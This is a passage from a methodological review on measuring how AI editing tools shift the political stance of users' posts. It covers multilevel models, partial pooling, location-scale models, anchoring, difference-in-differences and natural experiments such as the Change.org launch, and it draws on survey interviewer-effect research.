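A weakly informative prior helps by making very large standard deviations unlikely while leaving plausible ones open. It is a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (Yu, Elliott and Raghunathan, 2024) used a half-t distribution, which peaks at zero and has a long tail, for the standard deviation between interviewers. On a 100-point stance scale, a half-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 3 points would be reasonable. It puts half its probability below 2.3 points and 5% above 9.5. With the three shifts above, this prior narrows the interval to about 1.1 to 7.0 points.

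Most of that improvement comes from the prior, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with the prior's scale halved and then doubled. If the conclusion changes, three models were not enough to support it. It would then be more honest to use fixed effects and limit the conclusion to those three models.

### The editing experiment of Tsirtsis and colleagues

Tsirtsis and colleagues made the largest measurement of directional shift so far. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. Eight topics came from a collection of single-sentence arguments from the internet and six from a collection of tweets, with abortion appearing in both. The models turned the arguments into social media posts and improved the tweets. Eight of the models have open weights, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

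Every request included an instruction to make the post clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Each task had three wordings. For tweets, these were to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model answered each wording five times, so it produced 15 versions of every text.

For each topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues sampled up to 200 texts on each side. They subtracted the original's score from the edited version's, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Then they fitted this model separately for each AI model and topic:

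change ~ 1 + original stance + (1 | human-written text) + (1 | prompt wording)

In this notation, the first 1 is the intercept, or average change. Original stance records which side the text was on, and the terms in brackets are random effects. The text term accounts for the 15 versions of each text. There is no term for topic or AI model because each regression covers only one topic and one AI model.

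Gemma-3-12b-it, a small open model from Google, shifted the tweets significantly on all six topics. The 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and prior are right, all excluded zero. The shift was towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Results were broadly similar for the arguments and the other AI models, though a few combinations showed no significant shift. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), a news release about the study, reports that the models shifted texts in favour of positions including gun control and marijuana legalisation, and against others including the death penalty.

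These regressions leave out edits that changed a text's side. The table uses the published rates of such changes as a second measure of the shift. It gives the percentage-point change in the share of texts in favour, assuming that share starts at 50%. On feminism, for example, gemma-3-12b-it switched 60.8% of the texts that were against to "in favour" and 0.4% of those in favour to "against", which would raise the share in favour to 80.2%.

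| Task and topic | gemma-3-12b-it | GPT-5.6-luna | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving tweets** | | | |
| Feminism | +30.2 | +8.9 | +6.5 to +30.2 |
| Acknowledging climate change | +25.1 | +7.1 | +7.1 to +25.1 |
| Abortion | +7.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 to +8.2 |
| Hillary Clinton | +5.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 to +5.6 |
| Donald Trump | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 to +2.3 |
| Atheism | −9.0 | +1.0 | −9.0 to +1.0 |
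| **Drafting posts from arguments** | | | |
| Abortion | +20.7 | +8.2 | +7.2 to +20.7 |
| Gun control | +15.7 | +10.1 | +6.7 to +18.1 |
| Nuclear energy | +13.4 | +4.6 | +3.9 to +13.8 |
| Marijuana legalisation | +12.4 | +6.8 | +6.8 to +15.8 |
| Minimum wage | +4.2 | +3.5 | +2.6 to +12.4 |
| Cloning | +2.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 to +2.9 |
| School uniforms | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.9 to +7.0 |
| Death penalty | −10.7 | −4.8 | −10.7 to −4.8 |

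For topics with 200 texts on each side, the margin of error is less than 4 points either way, even if all 15 versions of a text always ended up on the same side. The changes on Trump and cloning are therefore too small to mean much, but those on feminism, gun control and the death penalty are much larger than chance would explain. The margin of error doesn't include mistakes by the classifiers that scored the texts, which could affect any of these figures.

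All nine models shifted opinions in the same direction on ten of the 14 rows. GPT-5.6-luna shifted them less than gemma-3-12b-it on nearly every topic, though it still shifted opinions on gun control by 10 points. It was the only model to move the tweets on atheism slightly towards "in favour". Model size is a poor guide to the size of the shift, since the larger Llama model shifted opinions on feminism less than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model shifted them more.

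Refusals could distort the comparison between models. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them, and for most models they made up less than 2% of responses. But gpt-oss-20b refused 8.9% of requests to improve tweets, mostly because of offensive content. If one side's tweets are more often offensive, the remaining tweets represent that side less well than the other.

### Checking whether the shift is real

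To check that the classifiers were measuring political stance, Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with gemma-3-12b-it and seven versions of its instructions. Three versions began by telling the model that it leaned conservative, supported conservative views or strongly supported them, respectively. Three did the same for liberal views, and the last had no such statement. As expected, the shift rose for Clinton and fell for Trump as the instructions became more liberal, and the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as they became more conservative.

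This shows that the scores respond to real changes in political content, but not that the estimated shift under neutral instructions is the right size. If the classifiers score all polished prose 0.03 too high, the error is present under all seven instructions and their order stays the same.

Another possible explanation is that language models write more cheerfully than people do. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, points out that this positivity could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. Röttger and colleagues found that readers thought writers sounded more optimistic with AI assistance (by 9.6 points out of 100) and less angry (by 3.7). A model that tends to be positive about any topic would produce many of the shifts "in favour" in the table.

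A general tendency to favour the stated topic would not easily explain the shifts against atheism and the death penalty. But these two exceptions don't rule it out, because a warm tone might suit religious posts and calls for mercy better than their opposites. A better test would present each issue in both directions, for example as support for gun control and as support for gun rights. If an AI moved texts 6 points towards gun control under the first wording and 2 points away from gun rights under the second, its political shift would be (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points, and its general tendency to favour the stated topic would be (6 − 2)/2 = 2 points.

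### What the intercept estimates

The intercept is the average change in scored stance when one AI model edits an evenly balanced set of these texts under these instructions, leaving out edits that changed sides. It does not estimate how far the AI would shift posts on a real platform. No users took part in the experiment, so nobody could reject an edit, ask for another or restore the original wording. The tweets also date from about 2016, and today's users may write differently.

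An even split between the two sides is convenient for comparing topics but unusual among real users. Suppose the AI raises the scores of opposing posts by 0.08 and those of supporting posts by 0.02. The average shift is 0.05 for a balanced set, but on a platform where 80% of posts are supportive, it is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.032. The estimates for each side are therefore more useful to a platform than the intercept alone.

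The meaning of the intercept also depends on how the regression codes the original side. If opposing texts are coded 0 and supporting texts 1, the intercept in this example is 0.08, which is the change for opposing texts only. If the codes are −½ and +½, the intercept is 0.05. Tsirtsis and colleagues interpret their intercept as the average over all texts, which requires the −½ and +½ coding.

With only three prompt wordings, the variance of the random effect for wording is hard to estimate, just as it would be for three AI models, and this makes the interval for the intercept sensitive to the prior. Treating the wordings as fixed effects would give a more precise estimate for those three, while using ten or more wordings would give a better estimate of the shift that users in general would get.

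### Partial pooling

A study with many topics often has few texts on each, so some topics will show large shifts by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each topic's estimate towards the overall mean, and moving imprecise estimates further. A multilevel model does this automatically. The formula is

pooled estimate = overall mean + weight × (raw estimate − overall mean)

weight = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

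where τ is the standard deviation of the true shifts between topics and SE is the standard error of the raw estimate.

Suppose a topic has a raw shift of +8 points with a standard error of 4, the overall mean is +2, and τ is 3. The weight on the raw shift is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the pooled estimate is 2 + 0.36 × 6, or about +4.2. Its standard error is √(9 × 16/25) = 2.4. The raw 95% interval, about 0.2 to 15.8, just excludes zero, but the pooled interval, about −0.5 to 8.9, includes it. If the raw shift had a standard error of 1, the weight would be 0.9 and the pooled estimate +7.4.

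Pooling is particularly useful for picking out the topics with the largest shifts, because the largest estimates are the most likely to be inflated by chance. Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted 126 separate regressions, one for each of the nine models on each of the 14 rows above. If no model had any effect, about six of the 126 intervals would still exclude zero. The shifts they found are too numerous and consistent to be due to chance, but a joint model would give better estimates of the smaller ones.

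Pooling only makes sense, however, if the overall mean is meaningful. The mean shift towards "in favour" depends on how the topics are worded, so replacing gun control with gun rights would change it. Pulling the estimate for the death penalty towards the average for gun control and marijuana legalisation would make little sense unless the analyst first scored all three from left to right. Even then, pooling will pull the estimate for a truly unusual topic too close to the mean. Publishing the raw estimates alongside the pooled ones lets readers see how far each has moved.

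### Different shifts for different writers

The basic model assumes that an AI moves supporters and opponents of a proposition by the same amount. Adding the writer's original stance as a predictor removes that assumption. A random slope for original stance also allows its effect to vary between topics. On one topic, the AI might move opponents up by 12 points and supporters up by 2. On another, it might move opponents down by 5 points and supporters up by 5.

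Random slopes make a model harder to fit. Hox tested slopes for four characteristics and found that only the effect of interviewing by telephone varied significantly between interviewers. When there are many candidate slopes, Hox recommends testing them one at a time and keeping those with significant variance. The analyst should use a separate score for the original stance, as described earlier, to avoid regression to the mean.

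Stance scores also have limits, which linear regression doesn't account for. A text that scores 98 on a 100-point scale can't rise by 5 points. Röttger and colleagues therefore used beta regression, which is designed for outcomes between two limits, and converted the results back into points.

### One model in two interfaces

The same AI model may power both an "improve my post" button and a chat window, with different instructions in each. The opinion shifts it causes in the two interfaces are probably related but not identical. Survey researchers have the same problem when one interviewer works both face to face and by telephone.

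Yu and colleagues examined whether the variation between interviewers differs between face-to-face and telephone interviews. In an Arab Barometer survey in Jordan, 31 interviewers worked face to face and 13 others by telephone. In the US Health and Retirement Study, the same interviewers did both, which makes the comparison cleaner by removing differences between the two groups of interviewers. The variances differed significantly for one of 12 outcomes in Jordan and three of 18 in the United States. That is only slightly more than chance would produce, though real differences are hard to detect with so few interviewers.

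The analyst can give each AI model two random effects, one per interface, and estimate their correlation, so that a model's shift in one interface helps predict its shift in the other. Suppose the standard deviation of shifts across models is 4 points in chat and 2 points in the button interface, and the correlation is 0.8. A model that shifts stance 3 points more than average in chat should shift it about 0.8 × (2/4) × 3 = 1.2 points more than average in the button interface.

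This again requires many models. With nine, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.96. With only three or four models, it is better to test each interface separately.

### Detecting homogenisation

An AI can make people's texts more alike without changing their average stance. The models so far would miss this, because they assume that the residual e varies by the same amount in every arm. A location-scale model estimates the spread as well as the mean. Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie, in *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data*, developed a version for interviewers. Adapted to a writing AI, its second equation is

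ln(σ²) = α₀ + α₁ × AI + vⱼ

where σ² is the residual variance, AI is 1 for assisted texts and 0 for others, and vⱼ allows each AI system to have its own effect on spread. The logarithm keeps the variance positive. A negative α₁ means that assisted texts vary less.

Röttger and colleagues found that apparent confidence varied less with AI assistance, which indicates how large α₁ might be. The variance fell to (20.5/24.1)², or 72% of its original value, which corresponds to an α₁ of ln(0.72), or about −0.32. They found a significant reduction in variety on 22 of 29 measures.

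Greater similarity also increases the clustering described in the first section. If the variance between AI systems is 12.5 and the residual variance is 612.5, ρ is 0.02. Reducing the residual variance to 72% of that value raises ρ to about 0.028, even though the variance between systems is unchanged.

Brunton-Smith and colleagues applied their model to a large British household survey. On a question about whether neighbours get along, the average ρ was 0.041, but it ranged from below 0.02 for some interviewers to 0.07 for others. On a similar question that people had answered on paper, where interviewers should have little influence, the differences in spread between interviewers almost disappeared. In an AI experiment, the unaided drafts can provide the same check, because writers assigned to different models should not differ before they see any AI text.

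They also warn that scores near either end of a scale have less room to vary. An AI that moves everybody from around 70 to around 90 will reduce the spread even if it does not otherwise make texts more alike. Pushing two opposing groups apart increases the overall spread, even if texts within each group become more alike. The analyst should therefore model the average change on each side before interpreting α₁.

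*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* finds that when several models edited the same student essays, the edits moved the essays in the same direction regardless of the model and made them less diverse. The embeddings of the edited essays fell in a region that contained none of the human-written essays. Because those embeddings capture content and style in general, a location-scale model of stance scores would still be needed to show that the opinions themselves had converged.

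### Are the directional and extremity findings compatible?

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models push both sides towards the same position, but Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance makes writers seem 4.5 points more extreme. These findings may seem to conflict because an opponent who moves towards the supporters' side becomes less extreme.

The two effects are compatible because an AI can shift opinions in one direction and also make them more extreme. If D is the directional shift, E is the extremity shift and nobody crosses the middle, supporters move by D + E and opponents by D − E. With D = 2 and E = 4.5, supporters move 6.5 points further in favour and opponents 2.5 points further against. Both groups become more extreme, but the average of a balanced population still rises by 2. With D = 6 and the same E, supporters move up by 10.5 and opponents by 1.5, which makes opponents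 slightly more moderate.

The second pattern seems to fit gemma-3-12b-it on feminism, where it moved most tweets towards "in favour". The first pattern is more likely on topics with a small directional shift. The regression that Tsirtsis and colleagues used can give both D and E. If the sides are coded as −½ and +½, D is the intercept and E is half the coefficient for original stance.

Röttger and colleagues' design would hide most of a left-wing or right-wing shift. If an AI moved everyone 5 points to the left, left-wing writers would seem 5 points more extreme and most right-wing writers 5 points less. In an evenly divided group, these changes would roughly cancel out. If 60% of the writers were on the left, the average extremity would rise by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point. To produce the whole 4.5-point rise, the AI would have to shift such a group by 22.5 points, so a left-wing or right-wing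 shift alone is unlikely to explain it.

The two studies also differ in ways that make their effect sizes hard to compare. Röttger and colleagues used paragraphs of at least 100 words, human readers and three commercial models from 2025. Tsirtsis and colleagues used tweets and single sentences, classifiers and mostly small open models. They also kept only originals that the classifiers had scored correctly, which would tend to make edits look more moderate than they are.

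Neither study reported both shifts for the same texts. The most likely reading of the evidence is that current models make opinions sound stronger in general and also favour one side on particular issues.

### Reporting the results

A report should state the main result in a form that others can use, such as "In 1,540 pairs of texts on 36 propositions, this version of the model moved stance 2.1 points to the left on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.7 to 3.5). The shift varied between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points." It should then give separate estimates for people who started on the left and on the right, so that readers can calculate the shift for a different population.

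The rest of the report should allow someone else to repeat the analysis and judge its weak points. It needs at least:

- the AI model's version, settings and full instructions, and the dates of the experiment
- the numbers of writers, drafts, topics and generations per draft, not just the total number of texts
- the full equation, with the reason for treating each term as fixed or random
- the priors, and the results with wider and narrower ones
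- the variance of each random effect, with an interval
- the raw and pooled estimates for every topic
- the number of refusals, rejected edits and changes of side, with results that include and exclude the edits concerned
- the size of any correction for scoring errors

Listing every term in the model would make omissions easier to spot. Röttger and colleagues describe random effects for readers, writers and propositions but none for individual paragraphs, although about ten people rated each paragraph. Ratings of the same paragraph resemble one another, so the reported intervals may be somewhat too narrow. A shift of 4.5 points across thousands of paragraphs would almost certainly remain distinguishable from zero if the model included a paragraph effect, but a shift of less than 1 point, such as the 0.8-point fall in apparent openness to changing one's mind, is less certain.

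Researchers should also publish their analysis plan before collecting data, because a multilevel model involves many choices that could change the result. Röttger and colleagues did this for all five of their studies and explained where they departed from the plan. For example, they had intended to analyse how much writers edited the AI's text, but edits were so rare that they instead analysed whether writers had edited it at all.

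## Estimating the shift without random assignment

A researcher who doesn't run the platform usually has only published posts, or at best a log of who used the AI and when. Writers chose whether to use the AI, so assisted and unassisted texts may differ for reasons unrelated to it. Survey researchers have the same problem when they can't assign respondents to interviewers at random, and some of their methods apply here. So do methods that economists use when a policy reaches some places before others. All of these methods replace randomisation with assumptions that researchers can only partly test with the data.

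### Two selections that look like influence

People who use AI differ from people who don't. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 public LinkedIn posts with a detector that estimates how heavily AI has written or edited a text. They compared the fifth of users with the highest average scores (heavy users) to the fifth with the lowest (light users). Heavy users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, against 5.9% for light users, and about labour and employment in 18.9%, against 12.3%. Scores were also higher in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain. These differences alone could account for any difference in average opinion between the two groups.

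The same person also gives the AI some messages and not others, so comparing each writer's assisted posts with their own unassisted ones doesn't solve this problem. For example, someone might post ten times about taxes. Five are angry posts written by hand, which score 40 on average. The other five start as calmer drafts that score 50, and the AI tidies them without changing their stance. The assisted posts then score 10 points higher than the unassisted ones, although the AI didn't change the stance of any of them.

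Wu and colleagues found that a LinkedIn author's posts were slightly less positive when they contained more AI writing. Positivity fell by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each 0.1 increase in an AI detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Yet in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers sound more optimistic. One possible explanation is that LinkedIn users announce a new job in their own words and use AI for routine posts about management.

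Giving survey interviewers even a little freedom to choose respondents can have a large effect on the results. *The Perils of Straying from Protocol* (Ngongo, Frick and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in an informal settlement in Nairobi with three trained interviewers. Answers already differed between the interviewers in the pilot, and the differences grew after the researchers let them speak to the closest neighbour if nobody was home at the selected household. The three samples differed significantly on six demographic characteristics, so part of the apparent interviewer effect came from differences in who had answered.

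### Separating recruitment from measurement

West, Kreuter and Jaenichen asked in 2013 how much of the apparent interviewer effect in face-to-face surveys comes from the respondents each interviewer recruits. They used a national survey in Germany in which each interviewer was responsible for a fixed set of cases. Their title lists sampling, nonresponse and measurement error as possible sources of the differences between interviewers.

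Separating the effects of sampling, recruitment and measurement requires records of the true answers for everyone in the sample, including people who refused. The researcher can then calculate the variance between interviewers at each stage. In an invented example, this variance is 2 for the true values of everyone assigned, 5 for the true values of those who responded, and 6 for the recorded answers. Sampling accounts for 2 of the 6, recruitment for 3 and measurement for 1. An analyst who saw only the recorded answers would attribute all 6 to measurement.

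Elliott, West and colleagues (2022) warn in *La méthode d'ancrage*, the French edition of *The anchoring method*, that differences in who responds can undermine random assignment, citing this study and an earlier one by West and Olson. For example, an interviewer may receive a random set of addresses but persuade mainly older people to take part.

For a writing AI, recruitment corresponds to who uses the tool and for which posts, and measurement corresponds to how the tool changes the text. The unaided drafts would correspond to the true records, but outsiders don't have them, so they need other evidence of how the users would have differed even without the tool.

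### The anchoring method

The anchoring method uses two measurements of each person. One is the answer that the interviewer may have influenced. The other, the anchor, is something the interviewer could hardly have changed, such as the person's age. The model is

y₁ᵢⱼ = μ₁ + e₁ᵢⱼ

y₂ᵢⱼ = μ₂ + uⱼ + e₂ᵢⱼ

where y₁ᵢⱼ is the anchor for person i, who spoke to interviewer j, and y₂ᵢⱼ is that person's answer. The interviewer effect uⱼ appears only in the second equation. The remainders e₁ᵢⱼ and e₂ᵢⱼ may be correlated, because a person's age, for example, helps to predict their health.

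That correlation is what removes the effect of non-random assignment. Take a telephone interviewer who works the day shift and therefore reaches older people. Respondents in the whole survey average 50 years of age and rate their health at 70 out of 100, but this interviewer's respondents average 62 and rate theirs at 63. Among people who spoke to the same interviewer, each extra year of age goes with a rating 0.5 points lower. An age gap of 12 years therefore explains 6 of the 7 points. Only the remaining point counts towards the interviewer effect. (The full model also pulls that point towards zero if the interviewer questioned few people.)

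A survey can look far less informative than it is if the analysis ignores how respondents were assigned to interviewers. A conference presentation of *The anchoring method* describes two interviewers, one of whom questions 50 people aged 65 or over and the other 150 younger people, purely because of their shifts. Treating the interviewers as clusters would suggest an effective sample size of 2 for estimating the share of older people. The correct figure is 200, because the shifts only changed which interviewer each person spoke to.

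Elliott and colleagues tested the method on simulated surveys with 30 interviewers, each assigned 30 respondents. They sorted respondents by a hidden variable, such as time spent at home, before dividing them among the interviewers. Two anchors and the answer of interest were correlated with the hidden variable and with one another. The table shows the average estimate of the interviewer variance when the true value was 0.1 and each variable had a variance of 1.

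| Correlation between the variables | No correction | Ordinary adjustment for the anchors | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| 0.50 | 0.361 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.179 | 0.178 |

With a correlation of 0.75, the uncorrected estimate was more than six times too large. Anchoring removed most of the error, but its estimate was still nearly twice the true value because the two anchors captured only part of the hidden variable. Anchoring did no better here than the ordinary method of adding the anchors to the regression as predictors.

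Anchoring's advantage was in estimating the survey's average. In the last row, anchoring always detected that the true average differed from zero, while ordinary adjustment did so in 62% of the simulations. The intercept of an adjusted regression equals the survey's average only if the analyst first centres the predictors on their means.

*The anchoring method* then applied anchoring to real answers from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large US telephone survey in which people rated their own health from poor to excellent. The anchor was a prediction of that rating from age, sex, college education and whether the respondent was white. Interviewers increased the variance of a state's average rating by an average factor of 2.06 before correction, 1.85 after ordinary adjustment and 1.51 after anchoring. Anchoring lowered the estimated factor in 45 of the 51 areas (the 50 states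 and the District of Columbia), and ordinary adjustment lowered it in 31.

So about half of the apparent excess variance may have come from which respondents each interviewer spoke to. But nobody knows the true interviewer effects in this survey, so the smaller estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The simulation is stronger evidence that the method works.

### Earlier texts as an anchor

For a writing AI, a natural anchor is the writer's average stance on the same issue in texts they wrote before adopting the AI. The AI cannot have changed those texts, and old opinions usually predict new ones well. In the equations, y₁ᵢⱼ becomes writer i's earlier stance, y₂ᵢⱼ becomes the stance in their recent posts, and uⱼ becomes the shift caused by AI system j.

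For example, suppose users of assistant A averaged 60 before adoption and average 63 now, while users of assistant B averaged 45 and now average 50. The current gap is 13 points. Among users of the same assistant, people who were 10 points apart before are typically 8 points apart now, so the old gap of 15 points would be expected to shrink to 12. The remaining 1 point is the estimate of how much further A shifts stance in favour than B does. Without the earlier posts, the estimate would have been 13 points.

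This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The earlier texts are free of AI.** Someone who adopted assistant A last year may have used another one before that. Texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are safer, but they predict current opinions less well.
- **The anchor is strongly related to current stance.** A weak anchor leaves most of the selection in place.
- **Nothing else connects the choice of AI with current stance.** If people who have recently moved to the left also switch to assistant A, their old posts won't reveal it.
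- **The texts are comparable.** The anchor describes the writer and not the message, so it can't correct for people who use the AI only for their calmer posts.
- **The scores roughly follow a normal distribution.** A simple for-or-against label needs a different version of the model.

*The anchoring method* warns that it may be impossible to isolate the interviewers' influence without a suitable anchor. It also says that even a good anchor can't replace random assignment, which removes unobserved differences as well as observed ones.

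An anchor doesn't help if everybody uses the same AI, because uⱼ and μ₂ are still aliased. With several AI systems, one can estimate only the differences between their shifts. To measure a shift they all share, the researcher needs recent posts by people who still write without AI. These posts show how far opinion would have moved anyway, provided that their writers resemble the AI users once the anchor is taken into account.

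### Difference-in-differences

A simpler method is to subtract each group's earlier average from its later one and compare the changes. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

| Group | Average stance before | Average stance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Non-users | 44 | 47 | +3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | **+2** |

The users moved 5 points in favour, but the non-users moved 3 points without AI. If the users would also have moved 3 points without it, the AI accounts for the other 2 points. The method compares only changes, so the users' higher starting point doesn't matter. With 2,000 writers in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual changes, the standard error is 20 × √(2/2,000), or about 0.63. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2.

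That interval accounts only for chance differences between writers. The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the AI (the parallel trends assumption), and a larger sample does not make this true. The table lists some ways the estimate of +2 could be wrong.

| What happened | True effect of the AI on users' texts |
|---|---|
| A news event moved users 2 points further than non-users | 0 |
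| Users were already moving 1 point faster than non-users in each period | +1 |
| A quarter of the supposed non-users had the same AI shift | about +2.7 |
| Non-users read AI-edited posts and moved 1 point as a result | +3 |

The hardest problem to rule out is that users' opinions might have changed differently from other people's even without the AI. If the users are mostly young professionals and the government announces a cut to student debt, their posts may change more than other people's because of the announcement. Researchers can check whether the two groups' opinions moved together before the users adopted the AI. If they did so for two years, they would more likely have continued to do so without it, though an event that coincides with adoption can still make them diverge. Researchers can also test an issue that the AI shouldn't affect. If the users' posts on that issue shift too,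 something other than the AI is probably responsible.

When people choose when to adopt the AI, they may do so just as their opinions are changing. For example, someone who becomes passionate about an issue may start posting about it and look for an AI to help in the same month. Their change of mind then looks like an effect of the AI.

Who posts can also change. Wu and colleagues split each LinkedIn author's posting history in half. Authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often in the second half, while authors whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less. Suppose that the first group averages 60 on some issue, the second averages 40, and they start with equal numbers of posts. Those changes in frequency alone would raise the average post from 50 to about 50.8. Averaging each writer's posts first, so that everyone counts once, prevents this. (AI isn't necessarily the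 cause of the extra posts, since authors whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more.)

Difference-in-differences and anchoring can disagree on the same data. In the example of the two assistants, A's users moved up 3 points and B's users 5. Difference-in-differences therefore suggests that A shifts stance 2 points less than B, whereas anchoring gave 1 point more. The estimates differ because difference-in-differences compares the later gap of 13 points with the full earlier gap of 15, while anchoring compares it with the 12 points expected to remain.

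The choice between anchoring and subtraction depends on why people's scores move closer together. Anchoring is right if opinions really drift towards the average over time, but subtraction is right if the old scores are merely noisy, because then the true gap hasn't shrunk. Averaging many old posts per writer reduces the noise and usually brings the two answers closer. If the methods still disagree about the direction of the shift, the data don't support a conclusion about which way opinions shifted.

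### Natural experiments

The comparison is more convincing when writers don't choose whether they have access to the AI, as in a staggered launch. In 2023, the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, and Australia got it eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this gap for a difference-in-differences analysis.

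Access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long. It also raised the reading level by about one and a half school grades and the average similarity between pairs of petitions by 0.056, or 23%. Petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

Corpus and colleagues dealt with several of the problems described above. They checked that petitions in Australia and the other countries had followed parallel trends before the launch, and repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India as additional comparisons. They found no sign that the tool had changed how many people wrote petitions. Among people who wrote two petitions, the second was 39% longer than the first when the AI was available only for the second, and about 6% longer when it was available for neither. Each person's second petition was compared with their own first, so an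 influx of new users can't explain the difference.

The researchers compared all petitions in countries with and without access to the AI tool, including petitions written without it. This avoids bias from people within a country choosing whether to use the tool, since Australians, for example, couldn't choose to get access early. The comparison estimates the effect of offering the AI. The researchers estimated that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in countries with access. If it didn't affect the other petitions, its average effect on those it wrote would be somewhat less than twice the effect of offering it.

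The same design would be riskier for measuring stance. On 14 October 2023, less than two weeks after the launch, Australia held a referendum on creating an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. The referendum is unlikely to have changed the length of the average petition, but it could easily have changed what Australians wrote about Indigenous rights. In a comparison of stance on that subject, any such change would look like an effect of the AI.

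Other natural experiments answer slightly different questions:

- **A change of model version** affects all of a tool's users at once, and the users are nearly the same people the day before and the day after. The jump measures the difference between the two versions. If the old model shifted stance by 4 points and the new one shifts it by 3, the estimate is −1, and the 3 points they share remain hidden.
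- **An outage** briefly removes the AI, so it can reveal the whole shift. But some users will wait until service returns or open another assistant, and those who post anyway may be the ones with urgent or angry things to say.
- **A withdrawn feature**, such as LinkedIn's post improvement tool, works like a launch in reverse. If stance moved up 2 points at the launch and down 2 at the withdrawal, a news event is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to reverse itself on the right day. The fall may be smaller than the rise if users move to a chatbot or have picked up the AI's phrasing.

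Short events also provide little data. If 2,000 posts appear during an outage and their scores have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error from sampling alone is about 0.56 points. If the platform's average also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard error is at least 2.1, and the researcher could reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more. Comparing with posts by non-users during the same hours can remove the daily variation that both groups share. Combining several outages also reduces the error.

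### Detecting AI-assisted text

Outsiders often have to guess which texts had AI assistance, and wrong guesses make the estimated shift too small. In the difference-in-differences example, suppose 10% of the people in each group belong in the other. The supposed users then move by an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 points and the supposed non-users by 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, so the estimate falls from 2 points to 1.6.

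The loss can be much greater when few texts are AI-assisted, because most of the flagged texts may then be false alarms. The general formula is

observed difference = true difference × (share of flagged texts that are assisted − share of unflagged texts that are assisted)

The table applies it to a true difference of 5 points and a detector that correctly classifies 90% of assisted texts and 90% of unassisted texts.

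| Share of all texts that are AI-assisted | Share of flagged texts that are assisted | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 16% | 0.8 |

A detector of similar quality could therefore be adequate on LinkedIn, where one 2026 estimate cited by Wu and colleagues puts the AI-generated share of long posts above 40%, but nearly useless on a forum where AI is rare. The detector they used distinguishes human, AI-edited and AI-generated text with 90% accuracy. They excluded posts under 50 words, as many political posts are, because short texts contain too little information to classify reliably.

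A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the observed difference by dividing it by the bracketed term in the formula. In the second row, that term is about 0.49, and dividing 2.4 by 0.49 recovers roughly 5 points. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost precision.

The correction also assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to stance. If the detector misclassifies confident, polished human writing as AI writing, it will flag more people with strong opinions, and the AI will seem to make opinions stronger even if it doesn't. Light edits are also harder to detect and probably shift stance less, so the flagged texts overrepresent heavy editing and the estimate doesn't apply to everyone who uses the tool. Using access to the AI instead of detected use, as Corpus and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

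### Field studies so far

The field studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here measured changes in writing around the arrival of AI, but they do not isolate changes in stance. The LinkedIn study covers topics, sentiment, length, format and engagement. The main results from Change.org concern vocabulary, length, similarity and the petitions' success.

Before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead, as a study of Reddit shows. Its first version reported that comments in political forums had become more alike after ChatGPT appeared. The reanalysis, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), attributes the apparent change to the length of the comments. Commenters who were active both before and after showed no significant shift. In the AskConservatives forum, newcomers wrote 73% of the later comments, and their comments were slightly more alike than those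 of established commenters. A researcher who compared only the forum's averages could have mistaken this change in membership for an effect of AI.

Text length is a particular danger because AI tends to make texts longer, as it did on Change.org. A stance classifier may give longer texts more extreme scores simply because they contain more evidence of the writer's side. Cutting all texts to a similar length and scoring them again would show whether length affects the estimate.

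The Change.org launch could also provide an estimate of the shift in stance, but probably not for a single issue. Corpus and colleagues had 42,111 petitions from the eleven weeks and 237,020 from before the tool's first tests. If 1% of them concerned a given issue and a tenth of those came from Australia, only about 42 Australian petitions on that issue would fall in those eleven weeks. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, so the study could reliably detect only shifts of 12 points or more. Combining many issues, all scored in the same political direction, would let the study detect smaller shifts.

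## Testing whether writers' own opinions change

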